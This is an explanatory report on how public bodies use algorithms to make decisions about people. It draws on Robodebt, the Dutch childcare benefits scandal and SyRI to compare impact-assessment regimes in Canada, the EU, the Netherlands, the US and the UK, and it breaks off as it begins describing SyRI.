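# Assessing government algorithms for their impact on citizens' rights: the model, the official and the power to override

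## How public bodies use algorithms to decide about people

Public bodies use algorithms to help decide which benefit claims to investigate, how much care to fund for an older person and whether to detain a suspect. An algorithm here is any set of computational steps that turns information about a person into an output the agency acts on. It can be a single formula in a payments system or a statistical model with hundreds of inputs. The output usually goes to an official, such as a caseworker, assessor, police officer or judge, before it affects the person. Agencies tend to point to that official when critics ask what happens if the software is wrong.

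These decisions affect legal rights, including the rights to privacy, equal treatment, social security and a fair procedure. Some governments therefore require impact assessments, which are structured studies of a system's likely effects on people and normally begin before the agency uses the system. These assessments should examine the sources of harm, and much of the harm comes from steps that involve no software.

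### The chain from data to appeal

A city that wants to find overpaid benefits might start with earnings records, addresses, household details and the results of past investigations. This data can be wrong or out of date, or it can be accurate but unsuitable because another office collected it for another purpose. A yearly income figure is all a tax office needs, but it can mislead a benefits office that works out entitlement every two weeks.

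A model turns the data into a score for each recipient. If the designers include nationality among the inputs, foreign residents may score higher for that reason alone. Leaving nationality out may not prevent this, because a neutral-looking input such as a postcode may track it closely. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) calls such an input a proxy. The score ranks people by estimated risk, but a busy reader can easily mistake a high rank for a finding about the person.

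Next, managers choose a threshold, the score above which the system flags a case. They may base it on the number of investigators they have or on a savings target. Lowering the threshold flags more people who have done nothing wrong, even though the model itself hasn't changed.

The flag goes to an official, who may accept a wrong flag, dismiss a correct one, or scrutinize some kinds of claimant more than others. The agency then decides whether to close the case, stop the payments, demand money back or impose a penalty. Law and policy determine how severe the consequences are, so the same error can leave one person with an hour of paperwork and another unable to pay the rent. The person learns of the decision from a notice, and an error is very hard to find if the notice gives no reasons or telephone number. An appeal can correct the error, provided the person has the evidence and stamina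 to pursue it and the tribunal examines the case instead of deferring to the agency. A successful appeal helps only that person unless the agency also changes how it handles other cases.

### Rules, learned models and degrees of automation

Some algorithms are rules that programmers write by hand, such as "if income on the tax record exceeds income declared, open a case". A lawyer can read such a rule and compare it with the statute. Other algorithms are models that a computer derives from data. Developers supply past cases (the training data), each with a recorded outcome (the label), and the software fits a pattern that links cases to outcomes. Nobody wrote the pattern down, so a reviewer has to test it on cases and study the training data.

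Murray, Cheong and Paterson (2023) observe in *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* that learned models behave less predictably than hand-written rules and tend to inherit biases from their data. They add that a simple rule can also reflect the prejudices of the people who commissioned it.

Systems also differ in how much they do without an official. A decision-support system gives an official a score, flag or recommendation, and the official decides. A fully automated system calculates the result and sends the notice with no official involved. The degree of automation does not depend on the software's complexity, since a crude rule can run fully automatically and a complex model can be used only to sort an official's in-tray. Calling a system "decision support" implies that the official can depart from its output, and whether officials can do so is at issue with Australia's aged-care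 assessment tool.

### Counting the errors

Suppose the city has 20,000 benefit recipients and has materially overpaid 1,000 of them, a base rate of 5%. The city's model flags 2,000 people, 600 of them correctly.

| | Overpaid | Paid correctly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 600 | 1,400 | 2,000 |
| Not flagged | 400 | 17,600 | 18,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 19,000 | 20,000 |

The 1,400 people wrongly flagged are false positives. The false positive rate is their share of the 19,000 people whom the city paid correctly, or 7.4%. The 400 overpaid people whom the model missed are false negatives. Precision is the share of flags that are right, which here is 600 out of 2,000, or 30%.

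The model finds six times as many overpayments as checking 2,000 recipients at random, which would find about 100. Yet seven in ten of the people it flags have been paid correctly. The city could truthfully advertise that the model classifies 91% of recipients correctly, but that figure is nearly useless, because a system that flagged nobody would be right about 95% of them.

Precision depends heavily on the base rate. Write *b* for the base rate, *s* for the share of overpaid people whom the model catches (here 60%) and *f* for the false positive rate. Then:

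precision = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

With *b* at 5%, the formula gives a precision of 30%. If the same model were used in a city where only 1% of recipients had been overpaid, and *s* and *f* stayed the same, precision would fall to about 7.6%, so more than nine in ten flags would be wrong.

The harm to the 1,400 people wrongly flagged depends on what happens after the flag, which these figures do not show. They may undergo an unnecessary check if an official looks at some payslips, or receive a bill for a debt they do not owe if the flag triggers a demand for money. Australia's government built a system that issued such demands.

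### Robodebt

Between July 2015 and November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services ran a scheme, soon nicknamed Robodebt, to recover benefits from people who had supposedly under-reported their wages. It used a hand-written rule and no machine learning. The software divided the income that employers had reported to the tax office evenly across the fortnights it covered, then compared each result with what the recipient had declared at the time. A recipient who could not explain a discrepancy could end up with a debt.

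A hypothetical case shows the flaw in robodebt's income averaging. Someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job, claims benefit for the other half and truthfully declares no income. Averaging spreads the yearly total of A$26,000 over 26 fortnights, giving A$1,000 for each, including the thirteen in which the person earned nothing. Australian law based entitlement on actual fortnightly income so that people would get help in the fortnights when they earned little. In *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, published in The Conversation, Peter Whiteford, an expert witness to the later inquiry, pointed out that students were especially exposed to this error because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

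That inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), compared the scheme with an older process that also matched tax and benefit records. According to its overview, which the law-blog post *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces at length, a mismatch in the older process only prompted a review. Officials picked about 20,000 files a year with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment, read each file, contacted the recipient and, where necessary, required the employer to supply details. Under Robodebt, the averaged figure was enough for a debt unless the recipient disproved it.

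The department planned 866,857 reviews for three past financial years, about fourteen times as many as the old process would have handled. In the terms of the city example, it drastically lowered the threshold. Large overpayments were probably scarce among the added cases, because officials had already worked through the most suspicious files for those years. The Commission said that a discrepancy did not necessarily mean an overpayment.

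Much of the damage came from the way the department dealt with people. Pilots in 2015 had shown that only about 40% of recipients made contact, so managers could have foreseen that many people would be given debts because they had not replied. Some letters went to old addresses. Staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to push people online. Recipients had to account for earnings up to five years old, although the department's website had advised keeping payslips for six months. Those who logged on and confirmed their yearly income were not warned that the software would then average it. The debt notices did not explain the calculation, and the department often added a 10% penalty. By late January 2017 the online system had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through it.

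The software also had defects. It sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, and it counted some earnings twice when employers' names didn't match. The averaging, however, worked as the department had specified.

Senior people had reason to know that averaging was unlawful. In late 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, had warned that it might not be consistent with the legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet a few months later did not mention averaging and stated that no new law was necessary. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official had intentionally misled colleagues while they were preparing that proposal, and that in 2017 another had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. It cleared four other people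 of corrupt conduct. The Ombudsman concluded in April 2017 that the system complied with the law, and the system ran for another two and a half years.

According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government unlawfully asserted debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people, roughly A$4,070 each, and recovered A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. The judge thought at that stage that a blunder was more likely than a conspiracy. Documents that the Royal Commission later made public supported the more serious claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), a second judge approved a further settlement of up to A$548.5 million and noted that the government had persisted with income averaging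 despite numerous tribunal decisions rejecting it. Those decisions had helped only the people who appealed. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) put the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

Bringing officials back would not have been enough to fix Robodebt. The Royal Commission, quoted by Murray and colleagues, found "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating and notifying debts during the online phase. But in the manual version that the department ran in 2015, staff also relied on the tax-office figures when a recipient failed to reply. Officials provide little protection against an unlawful rule if they have to apply it. The process that Robodebt replaced protected people because officials found out what each person had actually earned.

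### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, officials remained involved and the software was more sophisticated. The tax authority, which also pays childcare benefit, used an algorithm to score applications by their risk of inaccuracy, which Amnesty International calls a risk classification model. Amnesty's researchers found that one input was whether the applicant held Dutch citizenship. According to DutchNews.nl (2021), they concluded that people without it received higher risk scores as a result.

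The model had a serious defect, but nationality was also used outside it. The Dutch data protection authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million over records of applicants' dual nationality. The summary in Enforcement Tracker, a database of privacy fines, lists three uses of nationality data: assessing individual claims, combating organised fraud and feeding the automatic risk classification. The regulator found the data unnecessary for any of them. In a written answer to parliament, the Dutch government denied that the benefits service had actively selected people by ethnicity or descent. It conceded that a second nationality had been visible in the system that handled benefits, which means officials could see it whatever the model did.

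DutchNews.nl (2019) reported a childminding agency's complaint that a tax official was keeping records on parents with dual nationality. A daycare centre had noticed that half its parents had lost their subsidy, and nearly all of those were of foreign background. These allegations were under investigation at the time. The tax authority also kept a secret blacklist of suspected fraudsters. It held 270,000 names, according to DutchNews.nl (2021), including minors and parents caught up in the benefits affair. A press article in the AI Incident Database adds that being on the blacklist raised a parent's childcare risk score. One official's suspicion could therefore affect the computer-generated score that another official saw.

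Families were ruined mostly by what happened after selection, when the tax authority took an all-or-nothing approach to recovery. A parent who could not account for a small sum might have to repay the whole benefit. In DutchNews.nl's *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021), the public administration professor Bert Marseille describes a repayment of €10,000 over €10 that the parent could not justify. Marseille argues that the law did not require this approach and that the country's highest administrative court, which upheld it, should have stopped it.

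*Blind voor mens en recht* ("blind to people and the law"), the Tweede Kamer's 2024 parliamentary inquiry report, blamed all three branches of the state for failings that lay outside the risk model. It concluded that badly designed laws had erased the difference between fraud and an honest mistake. It also criticised internal business cases in which the expected proceeds of recovery became a reason to look for more fraud, even where there was none. Like Marseille, it faulted the administration and the courts, finding that the administration had acted unlawfully and that the courts had given people too little protection.

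The College voor de Rechten van de Mens, the Dutch human rights institute, examined the authority's working methods as a whole, looking at who had been selected for checks and who had faced further action. The trade publication Nextens reported that parents of foreign origin were eight times as likely to be regarded as potential fraudsters. The institute found enough evidence for a presumption of indirect discrimination, so the authority must prove the contrary in each individual complaint. Because the figure covers the whole working method, it does not show how much of the disparity came from the model and how much from staff.

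The government resigned over the affair, but doubts about the tax authority's software have persisted. *How the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens became a consultant to the Internal Revenue Service* (2025), by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, describes a dispute over whether the privacy regulator had judged more than 50 of the tax authority's algorithms unlawful or, as the tax authority maintained, had only raised questions about them.

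### Would a review of the model have been enough?

Whether a competent review of Robodebt's software alone would have found the central error depends on what it tested. Checking the code against its specification would have found some bugs but accepted the income averaging. Comparing averaged income with a few hundred sets of real payslips would have exposed the error within weeks. The comparison would not have addressed the missing telephone number or the burden of proof, however, and senior officials would have learned little from it that their own lawyers had not told them in 2014.

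In the Dutch case, a reviewer with the list of inputs would quickly have spotted citizenship among them. Even if the authority had then removed it, officials could still have seen a second nationality on their screens, the blacklist would have remained, and a parent whom the model had picked out for a proper reason could still have lost the whole benefit over a small mistake. An assessment of the model alone would probably have missed these problems.

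## Impact assessments: what they ask and whether they change decisions

In an impact assessment, an agency sets out what a system is for, whom it will affect, what could go wrong and how the agency will address each risk. If the agency starts early, it has time to change the design or drop the project. An assessment that covers the whole process, from data to appeal, could in principle catch a missing telephone number as well as a faulty formula.

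A fundamental rights assessment overlaps with other reviews that agencies carry out, such as the data protection impact assessment, which EU law requires when an organisation's handling of personal data is likely to put people at high risk. Blijden, Smeets and van der Reijt (2026), consultants who evaluated assessments for the Dutch interior ministry, note that this review concentrates on data protection, whereas a fundamental rights assessment also covers harm from other sources. For example, if a city stored residents' earnings records lawfully and securely but gave people only a week to repay a debt they could not check, a data protection review could easily miss the problem with the deadline.

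An audit compares a system with set criteria, usually once it exists, and the auditors often come from outside the team that built it. A conformity assessment under the EU's AI Act concerns the product. The company that supplies a high-risk system (the provider) must show that the system meets the Act's requirements before putting it on the market. The agency that uses the system (the deployer) does the impact assessment, because the same product can have very different effects in an office with time to check its output and in one without.

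### Canada's scored questionnaire

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which produces a numerical score, and to release the results before a system goes into production. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the rules also apply to partial automation, including cases in which an officer makes the final decision.

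As of May 2026, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The answers to the risk questions add up to a raw impact score of at most 169 points. Data accounts for up to 55 of these and impact on people for up to 52. The other four areas (the project, the system, the algorithm and the type of decision) share the remaining 62. The mitigation questions are worth up to 77 points, 10 for consultation and 67 for measures such as checks on data quality, audit trails and privacy safeguards.

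A department that scores at least 80% of the available mitigation points may deduct 15% of its raw score. Otherwise the raw score is unchanged. The result, as a percentage of 169, determines which of four levels the system falls into, and Appendix C of the directive sets out the duties for each level.

| Level | Score | Peer review | Final decision | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, little or no impact | 0–25% | None | System may decide alone | None |
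| II, moderate | 26–50% | Required | System may decide alone | None |
| III, high | 51–75% | Required | A human must decide | Deputy head of the department |
| IV, very high | 76–100% | Required | A human must decide | Treasury Board |

Suppose two departments both have strong mitigation scores. The first has a raw score of 58%, which the deduction cuts to 49.3% (58 × 0.85), so its system drops from Level III to Level II. The second has a raw score of 62%, which falls to 52.7%, so its system stays at Level III. Their raw scores were four points apart and in the same band, but after the deduction only the second department needs an official to make the final decision.

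Many systems could fall into this gap. The full mitigation deduction moves any raw score from 51% to about 58.8% below Level III, which is roughly a third of that band, and any score from 76% to about 88.2% below Level IV, which is roughly half of that band. A system that earns at least 62 of the 77 mitigation points gets the full deduction, and any other system gets none.

The discount gives managers a reason to test their data and set up a working appeal route early, and a department that has done both presumably runs a less dangerous system. But the points are interchangeable. A department can earn them with privacy and documentation measures, which do nothing for a person the system has judged wrongly, and the lower level can then remove its duty to have an official decide.

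Another weakness in the instructions is that a team that does not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This rightly counts against the department on mitigation questions, but on risk questions it lowers the raw score, so a team that has never examined its data can appear safer than one that has found a problem. Departments must also have documentary evidence ready, but they need to provide it only on request.

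The questionnaire covers data much more thoroughly than staff. Sixteen of the 65 risk questions concern data, but none of the eight scored areas is devoted to how officials work with the system's output. Some questions are related, such as those on audit trails, the reasons the system generates and recourse, but a department could answer them all well and still give its officers only three minutes per file.

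A system with a low impact score faces few requirements. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that helps officers prioritise a workload of claims lists a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29. This put the system at Level 1, which required no peer review, no notice to the people affected and no analysis of effects by gender and other characteristics. That may well be reasonable for a tool that only reorders a queue, but nobody outside the department had to check that this was all the tool did.

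Departments fill in the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before production, to confirm that the answers fit the system they built. They must then review it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. An agency that first used a tool to sort files and later let it close them would need a new assessment.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

The EU's version, the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), produces no score. Under Article 27 of the AI Act, public bodies and private companies that provide public services must complete one before they first use a high-risk system of a kind listed in Annex III, which includes systems for decisions on public benefits, policing and migration. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt. Banks and insurers must also complete one when they use AI for credit scoring or for certain insurance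 decisions.

The amended text, which RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems* reproduces, sets out six elements:

- the deployer's processes in which it will use the system;
- how long and how often it will use the system;
- the categories of people and groups likely to be affected;
- the specific risks of harm to them, in light of what the provider has disclosed;
- how the deployer will put human oversight into practice, following the provider's instructions;
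- what it will do if the risks materialise, including internal governance and complaint arrangements.

Unlike Canada's assessment, this one gives more attention to staff than to data. None of the six elements mentions training data, because the Act makes the provider responsible for it and the deployer works from the provider's information. One element covers processes and another covers human oversight, but the article requires only a description of each. An agency could truthfully write that a caseworker reviews every flag without finding out how long the review takes or how often it changes the outcome.

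Article 27 also leaves out some systems that can do great harm. It applies only to AI systems, which the Act defines as systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs (quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*). Robodebt's hand-written averaging rule probably didn't infer anything in this sense, so a European copy of the scheme could have gone ahead without a FRIA, although Canada's directive would have covered it.

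After the assessment, the deployer must send the completed template to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. The regulator does not have to approve the assessment before the system goes live. Public bodies must also enter a summary of the findings in an EU database, though entries on policing and migration go into a section closed to the public. A deployer may rely on an earlier assessment of a similar case, or on one by the provider, but must update the information when it considers that something has changed.

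None of this is in force yet. The duty was due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved it to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems. Lawmakers said that technical standards and national regulators were not ready. Systems already in use by then fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A risk model that a benefits office starts using in 2027 could therefore run for almost three years before the Act requires anyone to assess it.

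The same regulation lets deployers refer to the relevant parts of a data protection impact assessment that already meets one of the FRIA's requirements. This saves work, but it could also encourage agencies to treat the FRIA as an appendix to a privacy document. That document is least likely to already cover the parts of the FRIA about what officials do when the system flags a case.

The official template is still a draft. The AI Office, the European Commission's unit for AI, published it on 16 November 2026 and will take comments until 15 January 2027, according to the Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. The template uses questions to guide deployers through the six elements. The office is also looking for deployers to try it on one of their own systems. Once it is final, deployers will have to use it.

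Others have written guidance in the meantime. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, by the European civil society organisation ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, divides the assessment into five phases and is tailored to public authorities. In *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, the legal scholar Mantelero (2024) traces the legal origins of the duty and sets out the key elements of a model template.

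### The Dutch IAMA

The Dutch government commissioned its own instrument from Utrecht University in 2021, the year it resigned over the childcare benefits affair. The Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes ("human rights and algorithms"), or IAMA, is a set of questions for a group to discuss. A second version came out in February 2026. Digital Government's *IAMA updated to reflect practice and regulations* (2026), a Dutch government news item, reports that the developers simplified the tool, moved the guidance into a separate document and marked the questions that correspond to Article 27 of the EU AI Act. Dialogic's *Impact Assessment Human Rights and Algorithms (IAMA)* (2026), a note by the consultancy that helped with the revision, says agencies can use it to meet their fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) obligations.

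The instructions in the new version of *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* (Gerards, Muis and colleagues, 2026) call for at least a project leader, a data scientist and a lawyer. They recommend that four to seven people meet in the same room with a discussion leader. A typical schedule starts with two hours on the reasons for the system and on its data, followed by two hours on its use and the start of the rights analysis. After a break for the lawyer to do research, the group takes a final hour to reach a conclusion. The instructions warn against doing the assessment just before a delivery deadline.

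The team first states the problem the agency wants to solve, the legal basis for the system, who is ultimately responsible, and how the agency would stop using the system if it proved unwanted. The next part, on the algorithm and the data, has eighteen questions, some only for hand-written rules and some only for learned models. Two of the questions are whether the training data represents the setting in which the agency will use the model, and how good the model has to be, by which measure, before the agency accepts it. Another is what assumptions lie behind the decision rules. A team assessing Robodebt would have had to answer that the scheme assumed steady earnings.

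The third part deals with how the algorithm is used. Gerards and colleagues write that an algorithm as such never causes unwanted effects, which always come from how people deploy it, the context and the decisions they attach to its output. This goes somewhat too far. The Dutch risk model used citizenship as an input, so even a better-run office would have received a biased list. But the focus on use raises questions that a technical review tends to skip. The team must describe what happens to each output, what role staff play, how the agency communicates with people and how it will monitor the results.

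The rights analysis comes next and includes weighing the system's benefits against its interference with people's rights. The team then advises whether to deploy the system and on what conditions. The responsible manager or politician can be asked to approve this advice and must decide whether to accept the remaining risks. If the team is not satisfied, it adds safeguards or considers alternatives, then repeats the process.

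Among the instruments with a fixed list of questions, the IAMA comes closest to giving data and staff equal attention. Blijden and colleagues counted 57 questions in the first version, 23 on data and the algorithm and 19 on implementation and use. The IAMA also covers algorithms without AI. It works less well for products built on general-purpose AI models because, as Gerards and colleagues acknowledge, an agency that buys one can seldom find out what data the model was trained on or what bias it contains.

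Dutch agencies do not have to use the IAMA. In 2022 the Dutch parliament passed a motion asking the government to make it compulsory before public bodies use algorithms to evaluate people or make decisions about them. As of December 2025 the interior ministry still only recommended it, but was exploring whether to make a human rights assessment more binding for certain types of algorithm.

### The Council of Europe, the United States and the United Kingdom

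The Council of Europe, the 46-member human rights organisation, has a broader method called HUDERIA, which covers risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its Committee on Artificial Intelligence adopted the method in November 2024 as non-binding guidance. An assessor first studies the context to decide whether a system needs a full assessment, then consults the people it may affect. The assessor then judges how serious each possible harm would be, how many people it would affect, whether it is reversible and how likely it is. After that, the assessor plans how to mitigate the harms, and repeats the assessment as circumstances change. HUDERIA covers both the data behind a system and the setting in which people use it, but it leaves the depth of each inquiry largely to the assessor, so two agencies could follow it in good faith and produce assessments that can't be compared.

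In the United States, the White House Office of Management and Budget sets the rules for federal agencies. Its April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, applies stricter requirements to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. For each such system, the agency must complete an impact assessment covering the purpose and expected benefit, data quality, potential effects on privacy and civil rights, costs and an independent reviewer's findings. An official then signs to accept the risk. The memorandum deals with staff routines separately, requiring the agency to train the system's operators, provide human oversight and offer people a way to appeal.

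On paper these rules have more force than the European ones, because an agency that could not meet them by April 2026 was supposed to stop using the system. But agencies have wide room to avoid them. Each agency decides whether its own system counts as high-impact, and its chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would seriously impede critical operations. There is also little reason to trust the deadlines, since under the previous memorandum, from 2024, agencies obtained extensions for many of the systems they had themselves classed as affecting rights or safety.

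The United Kingdom has no general law requiring an algorithmic impact assessment, but public bodies have to carry out data protection assessments and consider the effect of their policies on equality. Central government departments must also publish a record of their significant algorithmic tools under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. The form has fields for the data and for how officials use the output, but it describes a system that the department has generally already decided to use. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that only 33 records had been published by that January. Critics in Parliament wanted public bodies to have a duty to assess systems before adopting them, and Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, introduced a bill to create such a duty in September 2024.

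### Do assessments change decisions?

The most direct evidence that assessments change decisions would be a list of systems that agencies had dropped, redesigned or restricted because of one, but no government publishes such a list. Public records probably under-represent successful objections, because a department that abandons a project halfway has no reason to publish its paperwork. Canada, for example, requires departments to publish final results only for systems that are about to go into production. A register full of approved systems therefore doesn't show that assessments never stopped anything.

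At least one assessment clearly ended in refusal, when a school in Croatia decided not to deploy the AI system it had assessed. But a school can probably give up a product more easily than a tax authority that has already budgeted for the savings.

Most of what is known comes from the Netherlands. Privacy-Web's *IAMA nuttig hulpmiddel voor gesprek over mensenrechten* reports on pilots of the first IAMA that Utrecht University and a government ICT network ran at fifteen government organisations. Some of the algorithms were only planned, while others were in development or already in use. Participants tended to be sceptical beforehand but pleasantly surprised afterwards, and they valued hearing legal, ethical and technical views in the same conversation.

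Blijden and colleagues report that participants in the pilots also had complaints. It was hard to get everyone into a room, the process took a lot of time, people read some questions differently, and they often did not know when an answer was good enough. The last complaint seems the most serious, because a team that cannot recognise an inadequate answer has no obvious point at which to stop the project. The pilots show that participants found the discussion worthwhile, but that is weak evidence that any citizen was treated differently as a result, and the developers of a tool may not be impartial judges of it.

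Blijden and colleagues then examined ten completed assessments, supplied by five of the dozens of organisations the ministry had invited to submit them. They graded 570 answers on whether each addressed every part of its question. Four of the ten assessments were of high quality, with nearly all questions answered in full and with reasons. The other six contained many incomplete or irrelevant answers, often just a few keywords. Six privacy assessments from the same organisations were more consistent, ranging from reasonable to excellent.

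Ten assessments are too few to generalise from, as the evaluators point out. The organisations also volunteered, so they may have been unusually interested in the subject or confident in their work. If so, the typical assessment is worse than these. The evaluators could not check the answers against the actual systems, so a complete and well-argued answer could still have been false. All ten used the first version, and the second may do better because it is shorter and clearer.

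The privacy assessments may have better answers than the IAMAs because Dutch organisations have been doing them for longer, because the law requires them in certain cases, or both. If so, the quality of FRIAs should improve after 2027. Privacy questions may also be easier to answer. An agency can look up how long it keeps a record, but it has to observe its caseworkers to find out whether they ever disagree with a score.

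Blijden and colleagues argue that an assessment can be useful even when the resulting document is poor. In every organisation they studied, the IAMA had made staff more aware of how they used algorithms and had started an ethical conversation that, according to the organisations, had hardly taken place before. This is plausible, but a conversation leaves little for a court, a regulator or an affected person to examine later. The evaluators also found that agencies still too often answered from their own point of view and neglected that of the citizens whom the system might affect, so officials could discuss a benefits model thoughtfully without anyone mentioning that recipients threw away their payslips years ago.

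### Who should do the assessing?

All these instruments leave most of the work to the agency that wants to use the system. The obvious objection is that the people who fill in the form often proposed the project, and their superiors may have promised savings from it, yet they choose which risks to mention and how to describe them. Robodebt supports this objection, since officials who left their own lawyers' warning out of a Cabinet paper would hardly have put it in a questionnaire.

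CECU's *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), a paper by a Spanish consumer organisation, warns that the FRIA could fall short because of its limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards. It calls for active participation in the assessments and enough transparency for others to oversee them. In Canada, *Phase 1 of Stakeholder Engagement on the 3rd Review of the DADM*, a summary of a consultation on the directive, records requests for a public register of automated systems, stronger oversight, and better assessments that are easier to find. Participants also asked the government to examine whether its existing requirements worked.

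Defenders of self-assessment reply that the agency knows how its work is done, while an outsider who visits for a week may see only the official procedure. They add that only the agency can change the design easily, provided it thinks about the problem early enough. They also argue that if an external body did all the assessing, officials could treat people's rights as somebody else's job. The Dutch evidence gives this argument some support, since the main benefit organisations reported was discussion among their own staff.

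An impact assessment is better at catching honest mistakes than deliberate evasion. A team that has overlooked the effect of a postcode may well discover it in a two-hour session with a lawyer and a data scientist. A team under orders to deliver savings can get through the same session by answering with keywords, so the agency also needs someone who can check the answers and has no stake in the project.

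Several of the instruments provide for review that is at least partly independent. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* requires a review for every system at Levels 2 to 4, though the department that commissions the review also selects the reviewers. The American rules call for an independent reviewer, who may work for the same agency. In the EU, the 2026 amendments allow national equality and human rights bodies to request documents through the market surveillance authority when they need them for their work. An equality body could use this power to compare an agency's description of human oversight with the complaints the body receives from the public. It would first need to know that the system existed and have staff with time to read the documents.

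## Judging whether an interference with rights is justified

An agency may still be allowed to use a system that interferes with people's rights. Nearly all fraud checks intrude on somebody's privacy, and courts accept many of them. The assessor has to work out which rights the system affects and how badly, and then whether the agency's reasons justify the interference.

### The rights most often at stake

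The model in the city example classifies 91% of benefit recipients correctly, but that figure doesn't show whether the 1,400 people it wrongly flags come mostly from one ethnic group. If they do, the city may be violating the right to equal treatment.

The model affects the privacy of all 20,000 recipients, including the 17,600 whom the city rightly leaves alone, because the city has linked and searched their records too. A more accurate model would not help them, and might need more of their data. Each person has their own right to social security, so a claimant whose payments the city wrongly stops gains nothing from its correct decisions about the neighbours. Liberty is also an individual right. If seven in ten suspects with a certain score go on to reoffend, a judge who detains all ten because of their score has locked up three people who would not have reoffended.

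A correct decision can still infringe the rights to reasons and to an effective remedy. A claimant refused without explanation cannot tell whether the refusal is right, and an appeal offers little remedy if the tribunal looks only at the data that produced the refusal.

### Grading the impact

Article 27 of the AI Act requires deployers to identify risks of harm but gives no method for grading them. Mantelero proposes a method that grades the risk to each right separately.

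The grade combines likelihood and severity. Likelihood depends on the probability of the harm and on exposure, the share of the at-risk group it could reach. Severity depends on the gravity of the harm, including its duration and the vulnerability of the people concerned, and on the effort needed to overcome and reverse it. Assessors estimate likelihood from comparable past cases and simulated scenarios, and rely more on case law for gravity. They use labels such as low, medium, high and very high because discrimination, unlike temperature, cannot be measured in units. The labels have an order but no fixed distance between them, so assessors cannot add them together.

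Mantelero would have the assessor measure exposure only among the people whom the system could affect. The 1,400 people wrongly flagged are 7.4% of correctly paid recipients. Measuring against the whole population would understate their exposure, since the share would be only 0.35% if the city has 400,000 residents.

Suppose the city stops a recipient's payments as soon as the model flags the case. An assessor might grade two of the rights like this:

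| | Social security | Privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | High: seven in ten stopped payments are a mistake | Very high: the city links every recipient's records |
| Exposure | Medium: 1,400 of 19,000 correctly paid recipients | Very high: all 20,000 recipients |
| Gravity | Very high: people may be unable to pay the rent | Medium: officials see details of income and household |
| Effort to reverse | High: back pay does not undo an eviction | Medium: the city can delete the linked file |

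If the city then has an official check payslips before stopping any payment, wrongful stops become much less likely. A single overall score would have hidden the fact that the privacy grade does not improve, and may get worse, because the official now reads people's payslips as well.

Mantelero counts a measure as mitigation only if it makes harm less likely. A hardship fund for people whose payments the city wrongly stops would soften the consequences, but treating it as mitigation would mean accepting the wrongful stops. Compensation can still be a backup for risks that the agency cannot eliminate.

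### The proportionality test

A government may limit most of these rights if it can justify doing so. Courts in Europe and many other places use some version of a proportionality test, which has five steps. A measure that fails any step is unlawful.

The first step is to check that the interference has a legal basis, meaning a law that authorises it and is clear enough for people to foresee how it could affect them. Robodebt would have failed this step because the legislation did not allow the department to base debts on averaged income. The city would need to point to a law that lets it link these records for this purpose.

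Next, the measure needs a legitimate aim, such as recovering overpaid benefits. Saving money by denying people benefits they are entitled to is not a legitimate aim.

The measure must also be suitable, meaning it can help achieve the aim. The city's model finds far more overpayments than random checks would, so it meets this requirement.

To judge necessity, assessors consider whether a less intrusive method would work about as well. If the model still found 590 overpayments without the household data, the city would struggle to justify collecting it. Mantelero recommends asking about alternatives to AI twice, at the start of the assessment and again at the end, when the team knows what the risks are.

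Finally, the benefit must be in fair balance with the intrusion. Suppose the city could find 450 overpayments by flagging only the 1,000 people with the highest scores. If it also flagged the next 1,000, it would find another 150 overpayments but flag 850 more people it had paid correctly. That might be acceptable if each of the 850 spent ten minutes sending in payslips. It would be very hard to defend if the city stopped their payments before checking.

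### SyRI

The Dutch welfare-fraud system SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or "system risk indication") failed the balancing test. Under a law that took effect in 2014, municipalities, benefit agencies, the tax authority and other bodies could ask the social affairs minister to link their records and search them for signs of fraud. The law allowed 17 categories of data, including work, tax, housing, debts, education and pensions.

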